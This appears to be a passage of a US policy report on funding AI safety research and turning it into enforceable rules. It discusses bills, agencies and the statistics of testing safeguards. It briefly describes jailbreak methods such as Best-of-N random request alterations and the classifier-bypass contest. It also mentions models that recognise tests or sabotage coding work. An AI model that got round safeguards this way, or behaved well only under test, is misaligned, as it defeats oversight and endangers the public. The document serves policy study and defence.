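AI Forge applicants estimate separately how much cloud computing or how many model credits they need, with no fixed limit. This is probably the programme's best feature. Under an ordinary grant, a professor who needs another 16 chips may have to give up two students to pay for them. The separate budget avoids this trade-off, although reviewers still decide whether an estimate is reasonable.

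Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A civilian agency or a small testing company could then use a tool that the Pentagon paid for.

The 12-month limit is the programme's main weakness. The average MURI award also comes to $1.5 million a year, but it lasts five years, about as long as a doctorate. A professor can't safely recruit a doctoral student with only a 12-month award. Teams that have already done half the work are best placed to have something to demonstrate after a year. That is fine if the aim is to finish promising tools, but some of the money will probably pay for research that would have happened anyway.

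AI Forge has not yet announced any awards. Its website listed no active projects in late August 2026. In late November it still showed no awards and gave 23 October, already past, as the date for universities to expect the next schedule. The $40 million would pay for 26 projects at $1.5 million each, or fewer if the computing and Riverside's costs come out of the same sum.

### What a civilian regulator could use

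DARPA wrote the agenda for soldiers and intelligence officers, who decide whether to use a system themselves. A civilian regulator has to decide whether a company may sell one to the public. Some research serves both purposes:

| Challenge in the first agenda | What it could produce | Value to a civilian regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Credible benchmarks for robustness | Repeatable tests of how well a system withstands attack | High, because a rule could refer to the test |
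| Predictive evaluation | Tests that forecast behaviour in real use and that a model can't game | High, for checks before release |
| Analysis of failures from outside the model | Evidence of what caused a failure after a long series of steps | High, for investigating accidents |
| Provenance | Records of where each part of a system came from and what has changed | High, for audits |
| Compromised training data | Ways to detect or limit planted faults | Some, for companies that supply critical services |
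| Control during operation | Ways to correct an agent without interrupting a mission | Some, for agents that run machinery |
| Continual learning | Protection for systems that keep learning in the field | Little, until such products are common |

The third row is especially useful because an accident investigator may not have access to the inside of a company's model. The second row concerns a problem that affects nearly every safety rule, since a model that recognises a test can behave well only while it is being tested.

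About a third of the 15 challenges would help a civilian regulator directly. The largest gap is testing whether a public model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, even though better tests for dangerous capabilities took six of the top ten places in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of specialists. The agenda also leaves out how chatbots affect their users. DARPA has already settled some questions that a regulator would want to leave open. For example, it holds that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make these systems secure.

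A benchmark built for a military mission will be designed for trained operators and attacks by a hostile state. A regulator who used it to test an AI customer service agent would need new attack scenarios and passing scores, although the method might still be usable.

CAISI already helps set the agenda, so it could narrow the gap at little cost. If it chose one challenge per cycle for civilian use and supplied the test cases, university teams would have a reason to build tools that a regulator can adopt.

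### A civilian alternative

Representative Kiley's bill, H.R. 6402 (full text on Congress.gov), would create a non-military grant programme. It would give the National Academy of Sciences a year to send the House Science and Senate Commerce committees a detailed plan. The plan would have to identify which areas of safe AI need more research and explain how the academy would invite proposals, evaluate the people it funds, and determine whether they achieved what they promised. The last requirement is a good one because few grant programmes check results well.

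But the bill provides no money. It asks the academy to propose a budget, and Congress would then have to pass a separate appropriation, so the first grants would be at least two years away. The academy is also an odd choice to run the programme. It is a private, nonprofit society that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, and its work for agencies is mostly writing expert reports. The drafting looks hasty too, since the bill gives the job to the academy's "Director", but the academy is led by a president.

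H.R. 6402 will probably lapse when the current Congress ends. A new version would work better if it gave NSF the money and asked the academy only for research priorities. NSF already has staff and reviewers, and it could reopen Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with a call focused on language models and agents.

### NSF's budget and leadership

It is uncertain whether NSF could take this on, because Congress hasn't settled the agency's budget for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The Senate's draft bill includes $8.8 billion for NSF (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, describes this as a modest increase, while House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut, which would leave about $7 billion. Current funding runs out on 11 December.

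The 2023 safety awards were about 0.1 percent of NSF's $8.8 billion budget, so the agency could afford a much larger safety programme even after the House's cut. But an agency with a shrinking budget tends to protect its existing programmes, and a new one would need someone senior to argue for it.

NSF has had no permanent director since April 2025. FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote* reports that Brian Stone, the agency's chief of staff, has done the job since then and plans to leave at the end of 2026. President Trump nominated James O'Neill, a technology investor and former health official, but Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate health committee, cancelled the vote in November, objecting to O'Neill's record as acting head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026) predicts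 that the decision will fall to the next Senate, which Democrats will control.

The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, is also empty. The White House dismissed all 22 members in April 2026 without giving a reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026).

Meanwhile, NSF is making fewer grants. At a House hearing in July, Representative George Whitesides cited figures from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants, showing that the number of NSF grants fell 55 percent and their total value fell 30 percent (FedScoop, *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*). If both figures are right, the average grant grew by more than half, but far fewer researchers got one. That is bad for a young field like AI safety, where nobody knows yet which of many small ideas will work.

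NSF is also consolidating and simplifying its calls for proposals, as Stone (2026) told researchers in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. This will cut paperwork, but it probably makes another dedicated safety programme less likely. Under a general call, a proposal to study deception in AI agents has to compete with proposals on databases and robotics, and the reviewers may know nothing about the subject.

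The administration has money for projects it favours. In July Stone announced $400 million over four years, ten times the size of AI Forge, for 20 laboratories in which AI systems run experiments.

### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body similar to CAISI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026 and brought the fund to £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute also announced its first 60 grants that month, to researchers in eight countries.

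Individual grants can reach £1 million, and Amazon also supplies cloud computing. First-round grants would have averaged £450,000 if they had used the entire fund, but the institute kept some of it for a second round, so the typical British award is much smaller than AI Forge's cap. Evidence from the Energy Department's small-business grants favours smaller awards, since small first grants did far more per dollar than large second ones, though those results come from companies rather than universities.

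The British programme covers the whole problem of keeping advanced AI systems to their intended purposes, not just the military's part of it, and invites people from fields such as economics, cognitive science and the theory of computation. It also accepts applicants from any country and from outside universities. An AI Forge team must work at an American university, so a nonprofit laboratory in California could apply to the British fund but could join AI Forge only as a university's partner.

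Pooling money from several governments, charities and companies made the fund grow quickly. NSF did something similar with Open Philanthropy in 2023, so it has a precedent for this approach. Company money brings conflicts of interest, but because British officials run the programme, developers have less control than they would over grants they awarded themselves.

The American programme isn't much slower so far. Britain took about seven months from launch to its first grants, and AI Forge had been recruiting universities for six months by the start of December 2026. But the British fund already has 60 teams at work, and CAISI will have access to its results if they are published.

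### Shared computing

Each of these programmes supplies computing to the projects it chooses. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to supply computing, data, software and training to researchers in general. NSF has run it as a pilot since January 2024, with help from other agencies and donations from companies.

The donations show how small the pilot is. *Voltage Park Partners with US National Science Foundation* (Brooks, 2025) reports that the cloud company Voltage Park gave about one million hours of computing. If each hour is on one chip, the gift would be worth about $3 million at $3 an hour and would keep 114 chips running for a year, while frontier developers train models on many thousands of chips.

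A federal task force proposed a full version of NAIRR in January 2023 and estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Jay Obernolte, one of the two sponsors of the Great American AI Act draft, had already introduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make NAIRR permanent. The June 2026 draft would also make it permanent, as Stringer (2026) explains in *The Great American AI Act*, and would open it to small companies as well as universities. Under the draft, NIST, NSF and the Energy Department would also build shared facilities where universities, national laboratories and companies could test AI systems together.

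Stringer expected only a few pieces of the draft to pass, as part of the annual defence bill. A permanent NAIRR would still need an appropriation each year, and House members who want to cut NSF by a fifth may not want to add $430 million.

NAIRR isn't a safety programme either. Most applicants want computing for biology, climate or general AI research, and giving everyone more chips will also make capability research cheaper. The race model by Jensen and colleagues shows why this could matter, although university projects are too small to have much effect on a race between frontier developers. Congress could reserve a tenth of the computing for safety research. That share would be worth $43 million a year, more than the entire AI Forge programme.

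### Getting access to the models

Researchers need models to study as well as chips. Open models are enough for many experiments, because anyone can download them, retrain them and examine their internal workings. But the most capable American models are closed, and outsiders can use them only as customers.

Researchers who test a model's safeguards may break the developer's terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get round them. The developer can then close their account and in principle sue. Researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works.

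In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy protects someone who looks for a flaw that lets attackers into a system, but it is less clear whether it protects someone who shows that a chatbot gives racist answers or instructions for making a poison. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

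In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 that would cover tests of generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The office concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from copyright law. This is a fair point, since a lawsuit is unlikely but a company can end a study halfway through by closing the researcher's account.

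In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers asked AI developers to make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws. The legal promise is not to sue them for this testing, and the technical promise is not to suspend their accounts for it.

The main objection to companies promising not to suspend testers is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could say they were testing the safeguards, and the company would find it harder to stop them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a developer could let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, and could give suspended users an independent appeal. Vouching works well for professors but less well for the independent testers who find many of the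 flaws.

Congress could write the promise into law. A researcher might qualify by registering beforehand, using only their own accounts, and reporting any dangerous result privately to the developer and CAISI 90 days before publishing it. Congress could also require developers to agree to this safe harbour before receiving other benefits, such as a safety tax credit or a purchasing preference. Adding that condition would cost taxpayers almost nothing.

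A safe harbour protects research that customers can already do, but many safety questions require more access. An ordinary customer can't examine a model's internal workings, test it before release, or switch off its safeguards to find out how dangerous it would be without them. Several developers also show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't check the full reasoning for signs of deception.

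Companies have offered modest help. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has given researchers up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic gives credits to outside safety researchers. If each run of an AI agent on a realistic task costs $1, running 100 tasks ten times each would use up $1,000 on one model, leaving nothing for a comparison or a second version of the experiment.

AI Forge could do better because frontier companies belong to its forum, and DARPA has promised universities access to those companies' models. In the first cycle, however, it offered cloud access instead of models that universities could run themselves. Cloud access lets a team study a closed model's behaviour, but probably not its internals. Unless the companies agree to more, university teams will have to do much of their interpretability work on open models.

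### What a three-year project costs

Suppose a university team wants to find out whether a monitor can catch AI coding agents that sabotage their own work. The team would train faults into open models, build monitors, and test them on commercial agents. It has a professor, a postdoctoral researcher, a software engineer and three doctoral students. The figures are illustrative and ignore pay rises.

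| Item | Three-year cost |
|---|---|
| Professor, two months a year | $120,000 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | $240,000 |
| Research engineer | $450,000 |
| Stipends for three doctoral students | $405,000 |
| Benefits for the professor, postdoctoral researcher and engineer, at 30% | $243,000 |
| Travel, publication and expert graders | $72,000 |
| University overhead, at 55% of the items above | $841,500 |
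| Students' tuition | $225,000 |
| **Total without computing** | **$2,596,500** |
| 16 rented chips, running continuously at $3 an hour each | $1,261,440 |
| Paid use of commercial models | $300,000 |
| **Total with computing** | **$4,157,940** |

Overhead pays for buildings, laboratories and administration, and each university negotiates its rate with the federal government. Tuition and large equipment are normally exempt, but rented computing often isn't. If this university also charged its 55 percent on the chips and model use, the project would cost another $859,000, bringing the total to about $5 million. The university would charge no overhead on the same chips if it bought them, so the rule can lead a team to buy hardware that will be out of date before the project ends. AI Forge avoids the problem by paying for computing separately.

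Cutting overhead would let each grant pay for more research, but the university would have to replace the lost money from other sources. NSF tried to cap overhead at 15 percent in May 2025, and a federal judge blocked the cap the next month. On this project, the cap would have reduced the university's overhead payment from $841,500 to $229,500. Some universities would turn down the grant or ask the professor to raise the difference from a company.

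The average award from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, about $1 million, would fund this team for about 14 months, without any chips. Spread over three years, it would support the professor and perhaps two students. An AI Forge award at the $1.5 million cap would more than cover one year of the team's $865,500 annual cost, which excludes computing, but the professor would have to find money for the other two years. The $40 million for AI Forge would pay for nine complete projects of this kind, and the computing that Voltage Park donated to NAIRR would supply the chips for two such projects.

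AI agents may change these figures more than any decision about overhead. With benefits and overhead, the research engineer costs the project about $907,000 over three years. A team that used agents for the engineering could spend roughly $300,000 a year on them instead and might get more experiments done. But it would have one fewer trained person when the project ended, and it would depend on a developer's model to build the tools that test that developer's products. A sensible compromise is to keep the engineer, give the whole team a budget for agents, and check the monitor on models from at least two other companies.

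Grants that start with one year of money and renew automatically if the team meets agreed goals would suit a project like this. The funder could stop failing work, as DARPA prefers to do, and the professor could still promise a student three years of pay.

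## Turning research results into rules that can be enforced

Even if the university team in the last example builds a monitor that catches most sabotage by coding agents, developers could ignore it. Before a government can enforce a rule based on the finding, people have to define the risk, agree how to measure it, design a test that gives the same answer in different laboratories, set a standard, write a legal duty and check that companies comply.

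Car safety has been through all of these steps. The risk is that a crash kills someone inside the car. Engineers measure it with dummies full of sensors and calculate a head injury score from how violently the dummy's head slows down. The test fixes the speed, the barrier and the dummy's position. A federal standard limits the score to 700 for an adult dummy, and carmakers must certify that their cars meet it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some cars and crashes them to check. The Associated Press drew the same comparison in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) and noted that AI companies share details of their models with government testers voluntarily.

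| Step | Who does it for AI | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Define the risk | Congress and state legislatures | Least of all, since several laws and bills use similar definitions |
| Measure it | Universities, companies, CAISI | Researchers can count a model's failures but can't convert them into a chance of disaster |
| Make the test repeatable | CAISI and other NIST staff | Results depend on the testers' skill, and a model may recognise the test |
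| Set a standard | NIST and private standards bodies | Agreement can take years, and developers release new models every few months |
| Write a duty | Legislatures and agencies | Laws refer to "best practices" that nobody has specified |
| Check compliance | Auditors, verification organisations, attorneys general | Few people are qualified, and nobody has a way to check the checkers |

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) are fairly precise. They cover incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, and in which a model helped someone make a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. But a tester can't work out from these definitions what score a model needs.

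### A worked example: one failure in 1,000

Suppose a law requires that a safeguard against requests for help with biological weapons fail at most once in 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts would be

0.999^n

which falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches 2,995. A tester who makes about 3,000 attempts and sees no failures can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the safeguard meets the rule. If the safeguard fails once, the tester needs about 4,750 attempts to support the same conclusion, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

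Good safeguards will often fail a test this small. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half what the law allows, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 attempts without a failure. In a fairer test of 30,000 attempts with up to 20 failures allowed, the same safeguard passes about 92 percent of the time, while one with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes less than 4 percent of the time. Software can make 30,000 attempts cheaply, so sample size isn't the main obstacle.

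The harder problem is the word "independent". Suppose the tester writes 100 dangerous requests and rewords each one 30 times. If the rewordings of a request all succeed or fail together, the tester has made only 100 independent attempts. With no failures, 100 attempts support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3 percent, a limit 30 times weaker than the law requires. Grading errors also increase the number of attempts needed, from 3,000 to about 3,750 if the grader misses a fifth of the failures.

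A tester works from a fixed list of attempts, but a real attacker keeps changing the request until something works. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a script that makes 3,000 random attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once, even though the safeguard complies with the law.

The attacker can then reuse whatever worked. Suppose people make a million dangerous requests a month and the safeguard normally fails on one in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the law allows, so about 100 get through. If someone publishes a trick that works 90 percent of the time, and only 1 percent of the requests use it, about 9,100 get through. The failure rate is now about nine times the legal limit, although the developer has changed nothing since it passed the test.

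*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block questions about chemical and biological weapons. In a two-month contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a single trick that unlocked full answers to all ten test questions. Anthropic then opened an updated version to the public, and within a week four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single trick that worked on every level. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the prototype also refused many harmless requests and Anthropic had loosened the filters before the public test. But a regulator who certified the filters based on the first contest would soon have been wrong.

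A better rule would specify the attacker. It might require that a skilled team with 100 hours and an ordinary customer's access be unable to find a trick that unlocks most of the dangerous answers. The sample size is then the number of teams, which makes the statistics much less favourable. If ten teams try and all fail, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of similar teams would succeed. Lowering that figure to 5 percent would take 59 teams, all of them failing.

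Regulators would need research showing how much a test's result depends on who is on the attacking team. If one gifted attacker finds tricks that 50 competent ones miss, a rule based on the average team would not protect against those tricks.

They would also need a way to forecast a determined attacker's success from a small test. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made some progress on this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They attacked models by sending thousands of randomly altered versions of each harmful request, with changes such as shuffled letters and switched capitals. With 10,000 versions of each request, they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-4o for 89 percent of the requests. The success rate rose along a smooth curve with the number of attempts, so a tester could run a few hundred attempts and estimate the success rate at 10,000. The forecast covers only that method of attack,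 though, and a new method could make it useless.

Finally, regulators need records of real attacks, so that the test resembles what criminals do, and evidence of how long a passing result stays valid. A one-year certificate makes little sense if attackers usually find a new method within a month.

### CAISI's mandate and budget

CAISI is the federal body best placed to develop such tests, because it can examine models that universities can't. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier agreements that it had renegotiated. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can see what a model could do for someone who got past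 them. The Commerce Secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

But CAISI can't require a company to submit a model or meet a standard. It has also stopped publishing its evaluations, so other testers can't build on its recent work.

The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and its name has since changed again. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

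CAISI has $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each team in the 59-team test cost $50,000, testing one safeguard on one model would cost almost $3 million, about 30% of CAISI's budget.

NIST, its parent agency, also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other groups. The consortium had grown to about 280 members by 2026 and now has six task groups, including one on the science of evaluation and one on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency hadn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so it is hard to tell whether two years of work produced any tests.

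Several bills would put CAISI into law, with very different budgets:

| Bill | Budget | What CAISI would do |
|---|---|---|
| American Leadership in AI Act, April 2026 | $10 million for 2027 | Research measurement and support voluntary standards, for six years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | The same kind of work, and license verification organisations |
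| Obernolte's separate CAISI bill, June 2026 | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Continue as the Center for AI Security and Innovation |

The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. In the same session, the committee approved other bills that would have NIST track AI flaws, help companies document their models, and research how to determine where digital content came from.

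A clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) would bar federal, state and local agencies from using information that a company shared with CAISI to regulate that company. The clause has a good purpose, because developers will share more if they don't fear punishment. But if CAISI found that a developer's safeguard failed once in 50 attempts, a regulator couldn't act on the result without repeating the test itself, and it might have neither the staff nor the access to do so. A narrower clause could protect trade secrets and early research while letting regulators act on a serious danger.

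The June draft does the opposite and gives CAISI regulatory duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office, the draft also adds special authority to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, which would help with hiring. But developers may become less willing to hand over models with the safeguards removed if the same office helps decide whether they have broken the law.

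### What verification organisations would need to know

The FRONTIER Act avoids this conflict by assigning licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the Under Secretary's duties in detail but mentions no budget for the office. The bill would charge large developers a registration fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

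A developer's duties grow with its size. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over the past three years. It must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in costs, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The verifier must report at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

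Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a literal reading allows any chance of catastrophe below 10 percent, which few members of Congress can have intended.

Even with a stricter threshold, no verifier could estimate the probability with any confidence. Consider the chance that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Suppose 20 groups a year seriously try, each has a 10 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, and the model's help raises a group's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. The model then adds

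20 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.04

attacks a year, or one every 25 years. Testers can estimate the 10 percent by attacking the safeguards. The number of groups and the value of the model's help are much harder to know. If each of those two could be ten times higher or lower, the answer runs from one extra attack in 2,500 years to four a year. Research can narrow the range, for example with trials that compare how far novices get in laboratory work with and without a model. Only intelligence agencies are likely to know much about the number of groups.

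The bill requires each applicant for a verifier's licence to submit a plan that proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before granting a licence, and must revoke the licence if technology makes the methods obsolete.

Supporters regard this as the bill's main strength. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification, argues that the technology moves too fast for Congress to fix a test in law, and that competing verifiers will improve their methods because they can lose their licences. This is a good argument against writing the one-in-1,000 rule into a statute. But if one verifier approved a model that a rival would have rejected, the government would learn which was right only after a disaster, and disasters are rare. Even then, victims couldn't sue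 a careless verifier, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

Federal rules require many medical laboratories to analyse samples whose contents the test organisers already know, and a laboratory that keeps getting them wrong can lose the right to perform that analysis. CAISI could test AI verifiers in a similar way by planting faults in models, as in the purchase guarantee example, and recording which verifiers found them. It would need to keep the faults secret and replace them often.

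The timetable is also very tight, since the Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. If it became law in March 2027, the rules would be due in September, before the first year-long projects under AI Forge could finish. The first licences would therefore rely on existing methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes these methods as a serious weakness, because evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they are meant to, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

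Under the bill, if the Secretary wants to suspend a dangerous model and the department has published methods relevant to the danger, staff must apply those methods and attach the results. Good published tests would make an emergency order easier to defend in the hearing where the Secretary has to justify it.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, 10^26 operations, but couldn't lower it. If researchers found that a model trained with a tenth as many operations could help someone build a weapon, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that model.

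### What Illinois auditors will check

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year. According to the law firm Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the audit covers compliance, so an auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its published framework. This is easier than judging whether the framework is good enough, which is the question under the FRONTIER Act.

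TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet is partly right. An auditor can check from records whether the developer reviewed its framework on time, who approved a release and who could copy the model. But if the developer promises to hold back any model that gives a novice "significant help" with a weapon, without naming a test and a score, the auditor has to decide what "significant" means, and two honest auditors could disagree.

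Developers have a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, because an auditor can't easily prove that a company broke a vague promise. Illinois could reduce the problem by requiring each framework to name the test used for each threshold. Auditors would then need an agreed way to confirm that the released model is the one the developer tested, and to judge how much changes to the model weaken earlier test results.

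They also need complete records. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), an opinion piece by an accountant, argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen and the verifier is truly independent. In the safeguard example, a safeguard that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 5 percent chance of passing the 3,000-attempt test by luck. A developer that ran the test 14 times would have about an even chance of passing at least once, and it could show the auditor only that result. If the law required developers to register each test before running it, the auditor would know about all 14.

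### How a university report shaped California's law

California has turned research into binding law faster than Washington has. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to undergo yearly audits. Newsom objected that the bill wasn't based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, and asked for advice from a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

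The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group concluded that the state should start by requiring more transparency, but it didn't endorse any bill. It drew on the history of tobacco, energy and the internet, where companies had often known about dangers long before the public did.

State senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency and incident reporting requirements, citing the group's work. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

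| The group's recommendation | What SB 53 requires | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Publish information about safety, security and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, and every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model | Where training data came from, and how models affect people after release |
| Encourage outside assessment | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors | Any duty to use them, and legal protection for independent testers |
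| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who assess or manage the gravest risks | Contractors and most other employees |
| Collect reports of harm | Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and the public can do so | Smaller harms and most near misses |
| Set sensible thresholds and keep them current | Thresholds for computing power and revenue, with yearly advice from a state department on changing them | Power to change them without a new law |

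Some of the gaps had political causes. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosure of training data partly because California already had a separate law on it.

SB 53's omission of near misses matters most for research. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, which would give researchers evidence about near misses. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near-miss reports because crashes are rare.

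California needed few steps to turn the group's recommendations into law because the recommended duties don't depend on a test. A state can require a company to publish its safety plan without knowing how to measure safety. California therefore skipped the measurement steps, and SB 53 doesn't stop a company from publishing a weak plan and following it.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Lawmakers who want stronger duties face the objection that the evidence isn't good enough yet. Two groups of academics published the main arguments in 2025.

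In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, and harms that are easy to count get more attention than diffuse or unprecedented ones. They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation.

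In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding rather than hype should guide AI law. They worry that rules based on speculation will target the wrong problems. They accept that uncertainty does not justify inaction, and they want policy to speed up the production of evidence as well as respond to it. Several of them, including Bommasani, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, also worked on the California report.

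History doesn't settle whether to regulate early or wait for more evidence. Waiting turned out badly with tobacco and fossil fuels, but acting early has sometimes turned out badly too. In 1977 Congress required a cancer warning on foods containing the sweetener saccharin after studies found tumours in rats. It removed the warning in 2000, once researchers had shown that the cause of the tumours didn't apply to people. Still, the mistaken warning did much less harm than the delay in regulating tobacco.

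The case for waiting is weakest for catastrophes, because a clean record is weak evidence about rare events. By the formula from the safeguard test, five years without an AI catastrophe show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly chance is no higher than 45 percent. A government that waits for a convincing record will wait for decades or until the disaster happens. The evidence has to come from laboratory tests, near misses and companies' internal findings, and governments can obtain most of that only by requiring it.

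The two groups are closer on what a legislature should do than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want legislatures to encourage testing before release, require companies to share more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also want legislatures to fund ways for scientists to reach consensus, and to reserve stricter limits for risks supported by credible evidence.

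Casper and colleagues want the government to pass a package of process rules immediately. Their 15 goals include a government AI institute, model registration, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, plans for shutting down models, incident reports and whistleblower protection. None of these requires proof that a particular danger is real, because their purpose is to find out whether such dangers exist.

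The disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete. Casper and colleagues treat missing evidence as a reason to impose duties on developers now, including outside assessment. Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on matching each duty to what scientists already know. Neither group's programme would include the one-in-1,000 rule yet, because no one can test for it properly.

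WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes two bills from 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way of shutting down advanced systems, while the Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST to develop methods for finding and controlling AI agents. A shutdown requirement is reasonable to impose early because an inspector can ask a company to demonstrate a shutdown. Rules for controlling agents depend on methods that NIST would still have to develop.

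For duties that need a better test, Congress could write the rule now and have it take effect a year after CAISI publishes a method that independent laboratories have reproduced. Companies would know what to expect, and researchers would have a clear target. But a developer that wanted to avoid the rule would benefit if the research stalled, so the law would also need a default. If no such method existed after two years, the law could require each developer to pay testers chosen by CAISI to attack its models for a fixed number of hours, and to publish what they found.

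## Protecting the research from its funders

A rule that takes effect when CAISI publishes a test works only if CAISI is free to publish. Rules based on university research have a similar weakness, because universities depend on companies for access to models and on the government for much of their money. Either one can skew the findings without anyone faking data.

### How honest research comes out skewed

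*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways companies influence research, mostly with examples from social media. The easiest is to fund researchers whose methods already suit the company.

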